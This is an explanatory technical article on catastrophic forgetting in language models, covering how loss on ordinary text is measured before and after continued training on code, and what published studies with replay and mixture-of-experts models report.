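# Catastrophic forgetting in language models: how much earlier text is retained after training on code

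## What is catastrophic forgetting in a language model?

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of earlier learning when it trains on new data. A language model that trains on ordinary text and then on source code can predict ordinary text less well after the second phase than it did after the first. Psychologists found the effect in very small networks in 1989 and 1990. It now matters to anyone who wants to keep training a large model instead of building a new one, because the usual training objective contains no term for the old data.

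### Prediction, loss and weight updates

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.08 to "that".

The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms produce, about 1.44 bits). If it is "that", the loss is 2.53 nats. Averaging over a text that the model did not train on gives the held-out loss:

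$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $T$ for the number of tokens. A lower loss is better. Many papers instead give perplexity, which is $e^{L}$. A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, equivalent to the uncertainty of an even choice among 20 tokens. A rise of 0.1 nats multiplies perplexity by about 1.1, whatever the starting loss. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, notes that perplexity is hard to compare between models that split text into different tokens. This problem doesn't arise when comparing one model's perplexity on the same text before and after training on code, because its tokenizer stays the same.

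Training lowers the loss by small corrections. For each weight, the gradient $\nabla L$ gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. An update moves every weight a little way in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each weight update. Training repeats this update over a large corpus. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Continual pretraining continues the same procedure on a new corpus. The model keeps no separate copy of what it learned earlier, so whatever it retains of ordinary text is in the same weights that training on code changes.

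Those weights are spread across the parts of a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their book, describe how a transformer processes a token. An embedding matrix turns the token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more. Each block adds to the vector, using an attention layer to bring in information from earlier tokens and a feedforward network to transform the result. The blocks nearest the input are called the lower layers, and those nearest the output the upper layers. After the last block, an output matrix has one row, or output embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final vector with each row gives that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. An English sentence and a Python function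 start from partly different embeddings but go through the same blocks.

### Why training on code disturbs text

Suppose that a model had only one weight, $w$, and that the best value for text was 0 and the best value for code was 1. Let the loss in each domain, counted from the lowest value it can reach, be

$$L_{\text{text}}(w)=\tfrac12 w^2, \qquad L_{\text{code}}(w)=\tfrac12 (w-1)^2 .$$

Training on text brings $w$ to 0. Training on code with a learning rate of 0.1 then moves $w$ a tenth of the remaining distance to 1 at every step, so after $k$ steps $w = 1-0.9^k$.

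| Training so far | $w$ | Excess text loss | Excess code loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Text, then 1 step on code | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.405 |
| Text, then 10 steps on code | 0.65 | 0.212 | 0.061 |
| Text, then 50 steps on code | 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Both domains mixed equally | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Each training step on code adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error on code. These changes also make the model worse at text, but the updates don't correct for this because they are calculated only from the error on code.

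The last row is joint training, in which the model trains on both domains mixed together. One weight cannot suit both, so it ends up halfway between the best values for each, and the model is mediocre at both. This model is worse at text than the text-only model, but it has not forgotten anything. Forgetting means that the loss on text has risen since the end of the text phase, and this model's text loss was never lower than it is now.

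A second weight would remove the conflict, provided that text depended only on the first and code only on the second. Real models fall somewhere between these cases, with billions of weights that both domains use to differing degrees. Write $g_{\text{text}}$ and $g_{\text{code}}$ for the gradients of the two losses. One small step on code changes the text loss by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{text}}\!\cdot g_{\text{code}} + \tfrac12\eta^2\, g_{\text{code}}^{\top} H\, g_{\text{code}},$$

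where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the text loss. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the first term is negative and practice on code improves text as well. When they point in opposing directions, text suffers. At the end of a thorough text phase $g_{\text{text}}$ is close to zero, which leaves the second term, and that is why the first step in the table costs only 0.005. The harm builds up as the weights travel further.

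Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, followed one route of this interference through a real model. For the output embedding $w_t$ of a token $t$, the gradient at each position is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y])\,h,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to $t$, $y$ is the token that really comes next, $h$ is the vector arriving from the last block, and the bracketed indicator is 1 when $t$ is the right answer and 0 otherwise. An update pulls the row towards $h$ when $t$ is right and pushes it away when $t$ is wrong. Take a word like "melancholy", which a code corpus may never contain. Its row gets a push at every position and no pull. Each push is minute, but Adam, the optimizer in common use, divides a weight's average gradient by its typical size, so a tiny gradient that always points the same way still produces a nearly full-sized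 step. By the end of the phase the word's probability has sunk, including in sentences where it belongs.

Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by holding selected groups of weights at their old values while the rest of the model trained. The new domain was Korean, not code. Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed between 31% and 51% of the forgetting in five of six settings. The sixth was a small model that had collapsed at its usual learning rate. So a good part of the interference in this test came from weights that were barely relevant to the new data. Because the softmax divides a fixed total probability among all tokens, a token can lose probability simply by being absent from the new data.

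### The findings of 1989 and 1990

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen encountered the problem when they taught a small network to add. They first taught it the 17 single-digit additions that involve a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9. Then they taught it the 17 that involve a two. Within one to five trials of the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of the old sums right.

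People forget more gradually than neural networks do. In an older experiment that French describes, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar task, it lost the first list abruptly, and this contrast is why the effect is called "catastrophic".

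Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found much the same result in networks that studied items one after another and were then tested on recognising them. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items once they began learning new ones. Their ability to tell studied items from unfamiliar ones could also fall as they learned more, a problem that gets less attention now. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network with some memory already in place, but none fixed either problem.

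French attributed catastrophic forgetting to a network's use of a single set of weights for everything it has learned. Sharing weights also lets the network generalise, because learning from one example changes its response to similar ones. A learning system has to be sensitive to new input without being radically disrupted by it, a problem known as the stability–plasticity dilemma. A lookup table with a separate entry for each input is at the stable extreme. Writing a new entry leaves the others unchanged, but the table has no output for an input it has never stored.

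The numbers from 1989 may not apply directly to language models. The scoring was strict, counting an item as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its target, and later work found that networks that failed this test could sometimes relearn the old items very quickly. The networks also learned the sums, a tiny domain, from scratch. French cites work from 1993 in which networks first trained on a random sample of a highly regular domain, and interference from later items in that domain then disappeared. Pretraining gives a language model this kind of preparation for more English. The same reasoning does not extend to code, because code is not a random sample of English.

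The transformer design does not remove the problem by itself either. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with two million weights on four small digit tasks in turn: addition, reversal, sorting and addition modulo 1000. As it learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

Marek and colleagues also ran the sequence with replay, mixing earlier data into the training on new data. Psychologists had tried this by the early 1990s, calling it rehearsal. In 1995 Anthony Robins showed that a network could do without the original examples. He fed it random inputs, recorded its outputs, and mixed these pairs in with the new material. A language model can produce closer substitutes for the original examples by generating text that resembles its training data. Before each new task, Marek and colleagues had a frozen copy of their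 model generate examples of the old ones, and mixing these in eliminated the forgetting. This was a toy problem, but it shows that the forgetting came from the training data and not from a lack of room in the network.

### Why text followed by code is a useful test

The Python line `return max(words, key=len)` might follow the English comment `# find the longest word`, and its tokens "return", "words" and "max" also appear in ordinary prose. But "return" is often followed by "to" or "home" in prose, and by a variable or a function call in Python. Training on code therefore changes many of the associations that text depends on, but code and text share enough that some of the practice may carry over. The overlap is much smaller when training switches to a language in another script, and much larger when it switches from news to novels.

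Code is also more predictable than English, even though its vocabulary is typically larger because programmers keep inventing names. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that with n-gram models, which predict a word from the few before it, the average negative log-probability of Java is about 3 to 4 bits per token lower than that of English, which means a perplexity 8 to 16 times lower. Strict syntax can't fully explain this, since *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found similar repetitiveness in legal and technical English and in the writing of people learning English. Some of it comes from how authors choose to write. In studies of forgetting, a model's loss on code and its loss on text therefore start at different levels, so a low average over both may hide a rise on text.

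Developers meet this domain shift whenever they turn a general model into a coding model, as with Qwen2.5-Coder. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) finds little to moderate forgetting from this kind of specialisation. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) likewise found a small average loss in general language performance, which varied across models. But commercial developers seldom train on text alone and then on code alone. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder's second phase used 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics, and that DeepSeek replayed 30% of its original data. The first phase is often mixed as well. Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, includes code, while the older C4 corpus filters it out. Because a released coding model that still handles English well has usually been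 trained on such mixtures, it is weak evidence of what training on code alone would have done.

Joint training, which mixes both datasets together, is the natural comparison for training on one and then the other. But a jointly trained model can also do poorly on one of the datasets. Marek and colleagues trained a model with six million weights on a mix of English and Spanish until it stopped improving. It was too small to reach a low loss on both languages at once. Someone who tested only the finished model might mistake its poor English for forgetting, even though it had never predicted English well. In sequential training, distinguishing forgetting from a failure to learn requires measuring the model's loss on the earlier text before the second phase begins.

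## How is retention of earlier text measured?

Researchers use a five-step protocol to measure how much earlier text a model retains. They record the model's loss on text before, during and at the end of code training, and how long the model takes to recover when it goes back to training on text. The loss before code training is the baseline for the later measurements.

1. Train a model on ordinary text.
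2. Measure its loss on a fixed set of held-out text, which contains no code and shares no documents with the training data.
3. Train the model on code alone. At short intervals, measure its loss on the same held-out text and on some held-out code.
4. Measure the text loss again when code training ends, and save a copy of the model.
5. Train that copy on fresh text from the original source, and count the steps it needs to get back to a chosen text loss.

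Measurements of text loss during code training show how forgetting progresses, and the measurement at the end gives the finished coding model's loss on text. The return to text matters because a model that has to relearn text from scratch and one that needs only a little retraining can have the same loss at the end of the code phase. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) makes this point about accuracy, arguing that erased knowledge and hidden knowledge cannot be distinguished by one measurement. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps, but a recovery test restored almost all of it.

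Loss on code is measured to check that the second phase worked, because a model that has learned no code will usually have forgotten little text. Marek and colleagues note that low learning rates can reduce forgetting but need many more steps, so a comparison after equal numbers of steps may favour whichever model has learned less. Comparing models at the same loss on code is fairer.

### The formulas and an invented example

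Let $L_0$ be the text loss at the end of the text phase, $L(t)$ the text loss after $t$ steps on code, $L_{\text{end}}$ its value when code training stops, and $L_{\text{return}}(u)$ the text loss after $u$ steps back on text. Then

$$\text{forgetting}(t) = L(t) - L_0, \qquad L_{\text{peak}} = \max_t L(t),$$

$$\text{fraction recovered}(u) = \frac{L_{\text{end}} - L_{\text{return}}(u)}{L_{\text{end}} - L_0}.$$

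The fraction recovered is 0 at the start of the return and 1 when the model is back at its old loss. It is useless when forgetting is close to zero, because a tiny change in the loss then causes a large change in the fraction.

The numbers in this table are invented. They are based on text that averages four bytes per token, so bits per byte is $L / (4 \ln 2)$.

| Reading | Text loss (nats per token) | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
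|---|---|---|---|
| End of the text phase | 3.00 | 20.1 | 1.08 |
| Peak during code training | 3.60 | 36.6 | 1.30 |
| End of code training | 3.45 | 31.5 | 1.24 |
| After a short return to text | 3.05 | 21.1 | 1.10 |

Forgetting peaks at 0.60 nats, then falls by a quarter to 0.45 nats by the end of code training. Returning to text recovers 0.40 of those 0.45 nats, or 89%. Measuring recovery from the peak would give 92%, but that figure would include the 0.15 nats recovered before the return to text.

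A rise of 0.45 nats in loss always multiplies perplexity by 1.57, but the increase in points depends on the starting loss. Perplexity rises by 11.4 points for a model that starts at 3.00 nats, but by only 4.2 points for one that starts at 2.00 nats. Bits per byte is needed only for comparing models with different tokenizers.

Relearning savings compare two training times:

$$\text{relearning savings} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{returning}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

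Here $n_{\text{returning}}$ is the number of training steps on text the text-then-code model takes to reach a chosen text loss, and $n_{\text{new}}$ is the number for a comparable model that starts with no training on text. If these were 400 and 5,000 steps (also invented), the savings would be 92%. The idea goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published his experiments on memory in 1885.

The hard part of measuring relearning savings is choosing a comparable control model. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught a language model invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". The control model saw the name and the answer equally often but never together, so familiarity with the words could not explain any advantage. Prior learning saved about 18% of the updates, which was less than one update because the facts were so quick to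 learn. For text followed by code, the natural control is a model trained only on code, because it already knows some English from comments and variable names, whereas a randomly initialised model would not.

Measured recovery time also depends on how often the model is tested. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models, tested every 100 steps and interpolated linearly between the two nearest results to estimate when a model crossed the threshold. This works if recovery takes thousands of steps, but a recovery of 40 steps is shorter than the interval between tests, so the estimate comes mostly from the interpolation.

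### Backward transfer across several domains

With more than two domains, researchers arrange the readings in a matrix. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing a model on all $N$ tasks each time it finishes training on one. If $R_{i,j}$ is its accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, then

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left(R_{N,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

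Each term is a task's accuracy at the end of all training minus its accuracy just after the model learned it. The formula omits the last task because no training follows it. With accuracy, a negative result means forgetting. If $R$ holds losses instead, the formula is the same but a positive result means forgetting. The sign is easy to get wrong. Atmuri, Kumar and Bhogarajula (2026) measured backward transfer in bits per byte in *The Art of Not Forgetting*, and they admit they inverted the sign partway through the project.

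Suppose that the invented model went on from code to mathematics, with these held-out losses:

| After training on | Text | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.90 |
| Code | 3.45 | 1.20 | 2.60 |
| Mathematics | 3.30 | 1.35 | 2.00 |

Backward transfer in loss is $\tfrac12[(3.30-3.00)+(1.35-1.20)]$, or 0.225 nats. Loss rose twice as much on text as on code, a difference that is lost in the average. Training on mathematics also reversed some of the increase in text loss caused by training on code, which is visible only in the text column. With training on text and code alone, backward transfer equals the forgetting at the end, 0.45 nats.

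Published definitions of forgetting differ, and the choice of definition affects the result. Yıldız, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, used the model's best perplexity so far on a domain as the baseline, which need not be its perplexity at the end of training on that domain. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, did the same with accuracy. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, measured the rise in loss separately for each source of text and counted any improvement as zero. If the loss on novels rises by 0.10 and the loss on news falls by 0.10, the plain average is 0, but the average with improvements counted as zero is 0.05. This method prevents a gain on one source from cancelling damage on another, but the result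 can never be negative, so it cannot show whether the new training helped overall.

### What a test only at the end misses

In the invented run, a single test at the end would measure 0.45 nats of forgetting but miss that it had earlier been 0.60. It also would not show whether the text loss was still falling, in which case more code training might do no further harm, or had started to rise again.

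Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, tracked the loss on the original text throughout the second phase of training. Their models had 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters and were trained first on general web text, then on specialist knowledge rather than code. They describe three possible patterns, in which the loss rises throughout, rises and then falls partway back, or rises and then falls below its starting value. Runs with different patterns can have the same loss when it is measured, so a single measurement may not distinguish them.

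Infrequent tests can miss a sharp drop in retention early in training. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) trained image classifiers on a series of tasks with replay and tested them after every update. Accuracy on old tasks fell sharply at the start of each new task and then partly recovered, a pattern they called the stability gap. On a series of 20 tasks, the finished model averaged 32.9% accuracy, but the lowest accuracy on each earlier task, averaged over those tasks, was 0.5%. When they tested only every 1,000 updates, the measured low rose to 3.6%. To keep frequent testing practical, they used 1,000 examples per task. A language-model experiment could similarly use a small fixed sample of text for the frequent tests and the full set for the main measurements.

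Zhou ran into the same problem with a language model. As the model trained on a stream of new facts, its advantage over the control on the old facts shrank and then partly recovered. At widely spaced checkpoints, the advantage appeared smallest at step 250, at 1.1 to 1.5 nats of log-odds. More frequent testing showed that the low point was actually between steps 75 and 125, at about 0.4 nats, roughly a third of the earlier estimate.

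*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports that a temporary drop occurs even when the second phase contains all of the old data as well as the new. Such a drop therefore doesn't prove that the new data lacked something. Some of it may come from how the optimiser handles a sudden change, and that part would appear even with the best possible replay.

### Comparison models

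Text loss could rise from 3.00 to 3.45 nats for several reasons, and other training runs help to distinguish them. The losses in this table continue the invented example.

| Model | Training | Text loss at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Text, then code | 3.45 |
| Joint | The same text and code, mixed | 3.10 |
| More text | Text, then more text for as many steps as the code phase | 2.92 |
| Code only | Code, with no text phase | 5.00 |

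The joint model is trained on the same data as the sequential model, in a different order. Its loss of 3.10 would mean that sharing the network between text and code raises the loss by 0.10 nats compared with stopping after text, and that the order of training raises it by another 0.35. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato ran this comparison on 20 tasks, each using images of digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, average accuracy was 53% for the network trained on the tasks in sequence and 83% for the network trained on the same examples shuffled together.

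Training a copy of the model on more text for the same number of steps shows how much it would have improved without the code. In the invented example, the copy's loss falls to 2.92, which is 0.53 nats lower than the coding model's. Of that gap, 0.45 is forgetting and 0.08 is missed improvement. Wang and colleagues ran this control with the same learning-rate schedule as the second phase. They found that, at least with a constant learning rate, the gap between the two loss curves grew in nearly the same way wherever in the first phase they switched datasets. The gap is therefore a steadier measure than forgetting, which also depends on how much the model would still have gained from more text.

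The code-only model's loss on text gives a rough upper limit for the sequential model's. Wang and colleagues expect that a model trained on new data for long enough will approach the loss of one that never saw the old data, and their curves moved in that direction. If the limit is 5.00 nats, the sequential model's loss has risen by 0.45 of a possible 2.00 nats, so it has lost a little under a quarter of the advantage that text training gave it over the code-only model. If the code-only model had reached 3.50 nats, the same rise would be 90% of a possible 0.50.

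None of these differences means much from a single run, because the result changes with the random seed, which sets the initial weights or the order of the data. In one of Zhou's designs, the advantage in relearning was 0.24, 0.19 and 0.08 nats for three seeds. Zhou had also planned to treat two models as equivalent if the distance between their output distributions was below 0.03. But models with identical training histories and different seeds were 0.04 apart, so two models that differed only in seed could have failed the test. Thede and colleagues ran each condition once and warn against interpreting small differences between neighbouring results.

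### Does the order of domains matter?

A model can be trained on text and code in only two orders. Both are worth running, because a model that forgets text after training on code may not forget code as easily after training on text. With more domains, the number of possible orders grows rapidly, and any single order may give unusually high or low retention.

Yıldız and colleagues studied this in 2024 with GPT-2 in four sizes, Llama 2 7B and RoBERTa, all of which are now old models. They trained each model on 159 domains in turn, taken from Wikipedia and academic papers. They grouped related subjects together in one version and shuffled the domains in the other. The domains included computer science papers but not source code itself.

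For GPT-2, the final model performed better on average across all domains when their order was shuffled than when related subjects were grouped. Grouping helped on recently trained domains, up to about 40 domains back, and the benefit then faded as the subjects grew less alike. When the researchers swapped the two halves of the grouped sequence, so that the academic papers came before Wikipedia, the final model became substantially worse on the papers and better on Wikipedia. A good final score on a domain may therefore reflect little more than its place near the end of the sequence.

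There is little evidence on how much retention varies from one shuffle to another. Yıldız and colleagues tried two further shuffles with the medium-sized GPT-2 and got median perplexities of 16.4 and 16.78, against 16.69 in the main experiment. They concluded that the choice of shuffle could be ignored, but they measured perplexity on each domain just after training on it, which reflects learning rather than retention. They also tried only one grouped order, apart from the swap. Atmuri and colleagues trained a small network of a quite different design on five domains in three different orders, and backward transfer ranged from 0.24 to 0.44 bits per byte.

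### Ways to get a misleading number

The learning rate is probably the easiest thing to overlook. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, and the loss falls quickly as they do. Suppose the invented model had a text loss of 3.10 before this decay and 3.00 after it. If researchers start the code phase from the earlier checkpoint, let the rate decay during that phase and finish at a text loss of 3.45, they will report forgetting of 0.35 nats. This is an underestimate, because the decay lowered the final loss but not the baseline. A better baseline would be a copy of the starting checkpoint that finishes its decay on text, which would put the forgetting at 0.45 nats. Researchers can also exaggerate forgetting by comparing a fully decayed text model with a coding model whose learning rate is still high.

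The learning rate is close to zero once its decay has finished, so developers commonly raise it again when the new phase begins. The equation that Wang and colleagues fitted to their curves predicts that raising the rate increases the loss even if the data stay the same. It also predicts that a higher peak rate speeds up learning of the new domain and increases the loss on the old one. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a related spike in the training loss during the first steps on new data. The spike was larger at higher rates, although the loss later fell below its starting point. The more-text control accounts for the effect of raising the rate if it follows the same schedule, including the increase. However, *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites work in which combining a higher rate with a little replay kept the damage to the original domain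 close to negligible in models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters.

A different problem arises when a model sees the same small corpus many times. It starts to memorise the corpus, and its predictions get worse on everything else, including unseen text from the same domain. Atmuri and colleagues first trained a small transformer on so little data that it saw the material 728 times. It ended up worse on every domain than a table of how often one byte follows another. The researchers rightly discarded its very large backward transfer of +5.93 bits per byte, because the model had learned nothing useful that it could forget. Using more data fixed the problem. For text and code, the remedy is to use enough code for the planned number of steps and to monitor the held-out code loss, which will start to rise if the model is memorising.

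A weak model can appear to forget little because it had learned little to begin with. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated-digit experiment, the sequential network had a backward transfer of −0.08 in accuracy after one pass per task and −0.40 after five. The extra passes made forgetting worse, but they also gave the network more to forget. Its accuracy just after learning each task, calculated from the published averages, was about 61% with one pass and 81% with five. Wang and colleagues' curves imply the same for language models. If training on text stops early enough, the model's text loss will still be higher than long training on the new domain alone would eventually produce. During training on the new domain, text loss can then rise at first and later fall below its starting value. Measured forgetting is then negative, more because the model started out poor than because it retained text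 well.

Models with different training histories can also look alike when both are damaged. Zhou tried a harsher training recipe that shrank the advantage of the learned facts over the control to 0.09 nats by pushing both models down to chance, with a perplexity of about 1,900 on the new material. Relearning savings measured from that point would have been meaningless, so Zhou left the recipe out.

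### When loss and benchmark accuracy disagree

Held-out loss covers every token in a text, while a multiple-choice benchmark counts only whether the right option scores highest. If a model's probability for the right answer drops from 0.90 to 0.60, its loss on that answer rises by 0.41 nats, but the answer is still correct. If the probability drops from 0.51 to 0.49 and there are two options, the loss rises by only 0.04 nats, but the answer is now wrong. A change in average loss therefore does not determine the change in accuracy, even on the same questions. Benchmark questions are also a tiny and unusual sample of text.

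The method in *Replay on Demand* chooses old examples for replay by how far the model's loss on them has risen, so Thede and colleagues tested whether that rise reliably indicates lost ability. They trained models on legal text or on German and measured both loss on general data and accuracy on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and multilingual skill.

| Model adapted to legal text | Rise in general loss (nats) | Fall in accuracy (points) | Loss on legal text (nats) |
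|---|---|---|---|
| 10% replay | 0.125 | 6.7 | 0.967 |
| Merged weights | 0.135 | 0.5 | 1.100 |

Both rows come from Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, an open model from Nvidia. To make the merged model, the researchers took a weighted average of the original weights (60%) and those of a version trained on legal data without replay (40%). The two models had forgotten about equally as measured by general loss, but accuracy had fallen thirteen times as much in the model with replay. The comparison is not quite fair, because the merged model had also learned less about legal text, where the original model's loss was 1.492. Still, the general loss alone would not have shown the difference in accuracy.

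Loss and accuracy can also rank two methods differently. When Thede and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on German, their own method led to a smaller rise in general loss than 17% replay (0.028 against 0.035 nats) but a larger fall in accuracy (6.1 points against 5.2). These are small gaps from single runs, though the same reversal appeared in the 4-billion-parameter version. The researchers attribute it to their use of Nvidia's data for both replay and testing, since Qwen's original training data are not public. By their explanation, a model that has finished training on its own data has little left to gain from them, but it can still improve on another developer's data by learning them for the first time, and that improvement can offset the forgetting of older abilities. Most of the discrepancy was in reasoning and mathematics.

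In studies of text and code that start from a released model, a rise in loss on held-out text is good evidence of forgetting if that text resembles the model's original training data. If the text comes from elsewhere, some of what the researchers measure may be new learning. Thede and colleagues also point out that their signal can only detect forgetting that raises the loss on the data they have. A model could lose an ability that the held-out text never exercises without any change in the loss.

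Held-out loss and benchmark performance often worsen and improve together. Yıldız and colleagues found that the medium-sized GPT-2 got worse at arithmetic questions while it trained on Wikipedia and improved again while it trained on most of the scientific papers, broadly in line with its perplexity. Held-out loss directly measures how well a model still predicts earlier text. Benchmarks are a useful second check on how much a given rise in loss affects the model's performance in practice. Measuring loss separately on different kinds of text, such as news, fiction and mathematics, can help show which kinds the model now predicts less well.

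## How much text prediction is lost after training on code?

Training on a large amount of code makes a language model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, at least when some ordinary text stays in the training data. In the most direct large-scale measurement, *Continual Pre-training of MoEs* (Thérien, Joseph et al., 2025) found that text loss rose by roughly 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, depending on the baseline, which is a 5% to 12% rise in perplexity. The models still trained on web text during the code phase, and nobody seems to have published a run of this size on code alone.

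### Web text, then code with 30% replay

Thérien and colleagues trained five models from scratch on 400 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of English web pages, and then on another 200 billion tokens, of which 140 billion were code and 60 billion were replayed web text. Replayed text made up 30% of every batch in this second phase. The code came from the Stack, a collection of openly licensed source files. Seven programming languages, led by Python and Java, made up 95% of the code. The rest was JSON, YAML and Markdown, which includes some English documentation.

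One of the five was a dense transformer with 571 million parameters, all of which it used for every token. The other four were mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has several feedforward networks, called experts, and a small router selects which of them process each token. Each of these four had about 2 billion parameters but used only 571 million per token. The best of them had 31 small experts in each layer, of which each token used three, plus one more that every token used.

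The table gives held-out losses in nats per token, with the perplexity on text in brackets.

| Training | Dense, text | Dense, code | Best mixture-of-experts, text | Best mixture-of-experts, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, before learning-rate decay | 2.881 (17.8) | 4.028 | 2.653 (14.2) | 3.715 |
| Text only, after decay | 2.825 (16.9) | 4.028 | 2.582 (13.2) | 3.715 |
| Text, then code | 2.939 (18.9) | 1.026 | 2.699 (14.9) | 0.924 |
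| Text and code mixed from the start | 2.866 (17.6) | 1.050 | 2.630 (13.9) | 0.935 |

The models learned a lot about code, and the dense model's perplexity on it fell from 56 to 2.8. The published code losses for the text-only models match to three decimals before and after decay. This is very unlikely for two different sets of weights, so one row probably repeats the other. The later fall in code loss is so large that such an error would hardly change the estimate of how much the models learned.

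### Before or after decay?

Thérien and colleagues report forgetting of 0.059 nats for the dense model and 0.046 for the best mixture-of-experts model. Both figures use the text loss just before the code phase as the baseline, when the learning rate was still 1.65 × 10⁻⁴. By the end of the code phase the rate had decayed to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and this mismatch understates forgetting.

The researchers also published the text loss of models that finished their decay on web text. Against that baseline, forgetting is 0.114 nats for the dense model and 0.117 nats for the mixture-of-experts model, about 2 and 2.5 times the published figures, respectively. Perplexity rises by about 12% in both models by this measure, instead of 6% and 5%.

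Even these larger figures leave out missed improvement, because there was no control run with 200 billion more tokens of web text.

Thérien and colleagues had a good reason to start the second phase before decay, because in their tests on German, models starting from undecayed checkpoints forgot less over the first 50 billion tokens and learned German about as well. But the choice of baseline affects one of their conclusions. They found that mixture-of-experts models forgot slightly less than the dense model, and suggested that this was because the mixture-of-experts models had more parameters. The published figures for code are 0.044 to 0.050 nats for the four mixture-of-experts models and 0.059 for the dense one. With decayed baselines, the mixture-of-experts figures are 0.113 to 0.121, and the dense model's is within that range, at 0.114. The mixture-of-experts models had gained more from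 decay on web text (about 0.07 nats, against 0.056), so leaving decay out of the baseline made them look more resistant to forgetting. The mixture-of-experts models still have a small advantage in the German runs with replay.

### Compared with joint training

Thérien and colleagues also trained new models on web text and code mixed together from the start, which helps to separate the effect of training order from the effect of learning both in one network. The jointly trained dense model ended with a text loss of 2.866, which is 0.041 nats above the decayed text-only model. Training in sequence added another 0.073 nats. For the mixture-of-experts model, the corresponding increases were 0.048 and 0.069 nats. On these figures, around 60% of the rise in text loss came from training on code second.

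The comparison slightly favors sequential training on text. Counting replay, the sequential models saw about 460 billion tokens of web text and 140 billion of code, while the joint models saw 400 billion and 200 billion. The joint models were still better at text and slightly worse at code. They also used a different learning rate schedule, with one long decay over the whole run, so the comparison only approximately separates the effect of sharing one model between text and code from the effect of training on one after the other.

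Thérien and colleagues conclude that continual pretraining can match full retraining, partly because the average of the text and code losses is so similar (1.811 for continual pretraining and 1.782 for full retraining in the mixture-of-experts models). But with continual pretraining, the text loss is 0.069 nats worse and the code loss is 0.011 nats better. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff for a developer who already has the text model, since the second phase alone takes a third as much computation as training on everything again. Full retraining is better for someone who mainly wants to preserve text prediction.

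### English benchmarks

The researchers also tested the models on ten English benchmarks covering common sense, reading, science and mathematics.

| Training | Dense, average accuracy | Best mixture-of-experts, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, before decay | 49.18% | 54.54% |
| Text only, after decay | 49.84% | 55.59% |
| Text, then code | 49.21% | 53.70% |
| Text and code mixed | 49.57% | 54.79% |

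The main published table pairs text losses from before decay with accuracies from after it. In comparisons between decayed models, accuracy fell by 0.6 points in the dense model and 1.9 points in the mixture-of-experts model. In comparisons between undecayed models, accuracy did not fall in the dense model and fell by 0.8 points in the mixture-of-experts model.

Results on individual benchmarks varied more. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. After the code phase, all five models scored 2.5 to 3.6 points below their decayed baselines on it. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the dense model improved by 3.6 points. LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, is close to ordinary text prediction. Accuracy on it fell by 0.6 points in the dense model and 1.1 in the best mixture-of-experts model.

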